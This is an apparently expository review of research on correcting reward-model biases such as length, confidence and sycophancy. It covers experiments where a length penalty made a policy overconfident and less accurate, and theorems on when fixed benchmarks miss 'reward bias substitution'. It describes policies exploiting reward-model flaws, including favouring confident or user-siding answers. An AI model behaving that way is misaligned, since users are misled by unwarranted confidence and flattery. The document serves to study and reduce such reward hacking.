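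The direction represents agreement, and a reward model should reward agreement when the user is right. Removing only harmful agreement would require a direction that separates agreeing with a wrong suggestion from agreeing with a right one. The researchers trained linear classifiers to find one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77. Similar classifiers for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and fell to between 0.51 and 0.77 after a single direction was removed. Unlike harmful agreement, length appears to be represented mostly by a single direction in these models.

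### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

All the results so far concern the reward model's choices. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can remove a bias from those choices and still fail in training, because the policy shifts to another feature that the reward model scores too highly. They call this reward bias substitution.

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for length from its score:

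reward = r(x, y) − λ × tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. The λ = 0 runs have no penalty and serve as the control. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions in its own words, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
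| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | no change | no change |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. The policy also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. In the control runs, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty, rather than ordinary RLHF, caused these changes. The policy's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

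A plausible mechanism is that words of doubt make answers longer. At λ = 8, the seven extra words in the unsure opening that Fein and colleagues tested lower the score by at least 0.56 points. This reward model already strongly favors direct answers, so the length penalty adds to an existing penalty for doubt.

The experiment doesn't establish that the reward for confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Accuracy might instead have fallen because the policy wrote less before committing to an answer, which made its recall of facts less reliable. Repeating the runs with the uncertainty direction removed from the reward model would help separate the two explanations. The case also counts as harmful only if TriviaQA is the measure of quality, since MMLU accuracy didn't change.

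The penalty was also large. According to Fein and colleagues, this reward model gives the chosen answers in RewardBench 2 an average of about 18 points and the rejected ones about −2. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points, most of that gap. GRPO only compares answers within a group, but an answer 50 tokens longer than another still needs 4 extra points to offset the penalty. The researchers also did not fit the penalty to a measured bias, and this reward model's scores correlate only weakly with length among answers to the same prompt.

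The experiment is therefore good evidence that a crude length penalty can harm one small policy in ways that checking length would miss. It is weaker evidence about corrections fitted to a reward model's actual bias. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the length term Park and colleagues added to DPO has, in theory, the same optimum as a fixed penalty per token. Win rates held up in the runs with that term, although nobody measured confidence.

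### What a fixed test set can't detect

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained with the original reward model to one trained with the corrected version. They look at the changes in true quality and in every style feature that the correction did not target.

| True quality | Other style features stay the same | Another style feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
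| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove that no metric computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell success, substitution and overcorrection apart, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. This result applies to accuracy on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and to any measure of how strongly a reward model's scores depend on length.

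The proof uses an artificial example in which answers have only three features: length, confidence and quality. The reward model's score is the sum of all three, while the true reward is quality alone. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test set the three features are unrelated, and the correction looks perfect.

Its effect in training depends on the starting policy. If a policy's longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length was also raising quality, and removing that reward lowers it again. If its longer answers tend to be worse, removing the reward helps. With normally distributed features that each have a standard deviation of 1, the correction changes the trained policy's average for any other feature by

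−(that feature's correlation with length in the starting policy's answers) / β

The table applies this to four starting policies with β = 1. The proof allows any small positive number in place of the 0.1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
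| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so they get the same benchmark scores. The outcome depends on correlations in the starting policy's answers, which the test set doesn't contain.

Confidence decreases in the substitution row. The definition counts any change in another style feature, in either direction, so a correction that also reduced overconfidence would go in the right-hand column, although "substitution" is a slightly misleading name for it. The formula produces the rise in confidence seen in the GRPO experiment only if the starting policy's confident answers are shorter than its doubtful ones.

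Style features correlate with each other in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A reward that favors short answers could therefore encourage a policy to side with the user, although this didn't happen in the GRPO runs.

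The theorem rules out a guarantee, but benchmark scores can still predict a good deal. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models, trained on labels with varying amounts of noise, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. The proof also relies on test answers that don't come from the starting policy. With that policy's own answers, a researcher could weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy mostly writes answers that the starting policy rarely produced.

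According to a second theorem, measuring the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because the outcomes are defined by the changes the researcher would measure. In practice, the researcher would use the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then check quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families and reporting how much the correction changed the spread of the scores.

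They also suggest applying only part of a correction when the full version lowers quality. If a partial correction improves on the original, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the correction is probably removing something that matters for quality.

These checks still need a measure of true quality, which is hardest to get for open-ended requests, where reward models are needed most. They can also only rule out changes in features the researcher thought to measure.

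### Success on pooled answers, failure within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' local-regression correction on five reward models, with 64 answers to each prompt. Pooled over all AlpacaEval prompts, the mean absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlations for them are those within each prompt. The table shows these correlations as Fein and colleagues report them.

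| Reward model | AlpacaEval: original | Local regression | Direction removed | GSM8K: original | Local regression | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 |
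| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 |

On AlpacaEval, local regression turned three of the four recent models' correlations with length from positive to negative. AllenAI-Llama-8B's was negative both before and after. On GSM8K, where the four models had shown almost no length bias, the correction created a positive one.

Pooling is probably the cause. In the earlier example of two questions about Australia, the pooled scores rise by about 0.015 points per word, although longer answers score lower within each question. The longest answer to the second question is 20 words longer than the shortest and scores 0.4 points lower. Subtracting the pooled trend widens that gap to 0.7 points, so the correction strengthens the existing penalty on length.

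Correcting the scores had mostly small effects on the selected answers. On GSM8K, the share of correct picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI-Llama-8B and changed by at most 0.6 points with the other four reward models. On AlpacaEval, the new picks did significantly worse than the original picks for two reward models and significantly better for two others.

Removing a direction brought the within-prompt correlations closer to zero in nearly every case, and the new picks beat the original picks on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the new picks won only 46.2% of comparisons, compared with 48.7% for local regression, even though the correlation with length had almost disappeared.

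The two papers report the same comparison and share several authors, who were testing a competing method against their own. For AlpacaEval, they built a new direction from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a direction that works on one kind of prompt may not work well on another. An independent replication would be useful, particularly one that fitted the regression within prompts.

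### How common is substitution?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test above. Another twelve measured the trained policy or the selected answers and found an improvement, but didn't report enough about other style features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in policy quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

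The people who did this review had just proposed the standard they used, so it is unsurprising that no earlier work met it. The review shows that substitution could have gone unnoticed in many of these studies, but not how often it happened.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

All of the corrections above require a developer to decide in advance which bias to remove. BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, prepares edits for several features and then selects among them for each new set of answers.

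It begins with a small network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that describes the difference between two answers' activations using only a few active components at a time. Training ties some components to named features. The length component, for example, is trained to track natural differences in word count and to move in the right direction when a language model lengthens or shortens an answer. A separate part of the loss absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, so that the rewriter's habits aren't mistaken for length or confidence.

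For each feature, C is the covariance between the activations and that feature's component. The edit changes the output layer's weights w:

w′ = w − s × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

When the strength s is 1, the scores no longer covary with the component on the data used to build the edit. Liu and colleagues choose the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed limit. In a model with a linear output layer, removing a direction from the activations is equivalent to changing the weights in this way. BiasReducer therefore makes the same type of edit as Fein and colleagues, but finds the direction and strength differently.

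For a new dataset, the method ranks the features twice, once by how strongly the scores vary with each feature and once by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and applies the top-ranked edits. This requires the answers and their scores, but no labels that identify the better answer.

Making several edits at once raised the mean accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, from 32.8% to 50.8% on the chatbot pairs in which a person had preferred the shorter answer, and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. A single edit produced most of these gains (6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, respectively). Further training on rewritten pairs, which resembles the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by only 2.0 points.

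The first two tests can't detect overcorrection. The better answer in each of their pairs is the plainer or shorter one, so a reward model with a new bias toward brevity would also score higher. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the correct answer is the more elaborate one, would be a more direct check.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect on two policies from different model families, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using one of the five reward models with best-of-n and GRPO. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found less unnecessary verbosity and less sycophancy with the edited reward model, at comparable quality. This test comes closer than a benchmark score to what Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because it examines the policies' own answers and more than one feature. However, the judge's three criteria don't include stated confidence,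 and the judge could miss a loss of factual accuracy like the one on TriviaQA when assessing quality.

BiasReducer's choice of edits also depends on the answers available at the time. A policy's answers change during training, so confidence might matter little at the start and a great deal later. Since the method needs no preference labels, a developer could select the edits again as training proceeds, but the reward would then change while the policy is learning from it.
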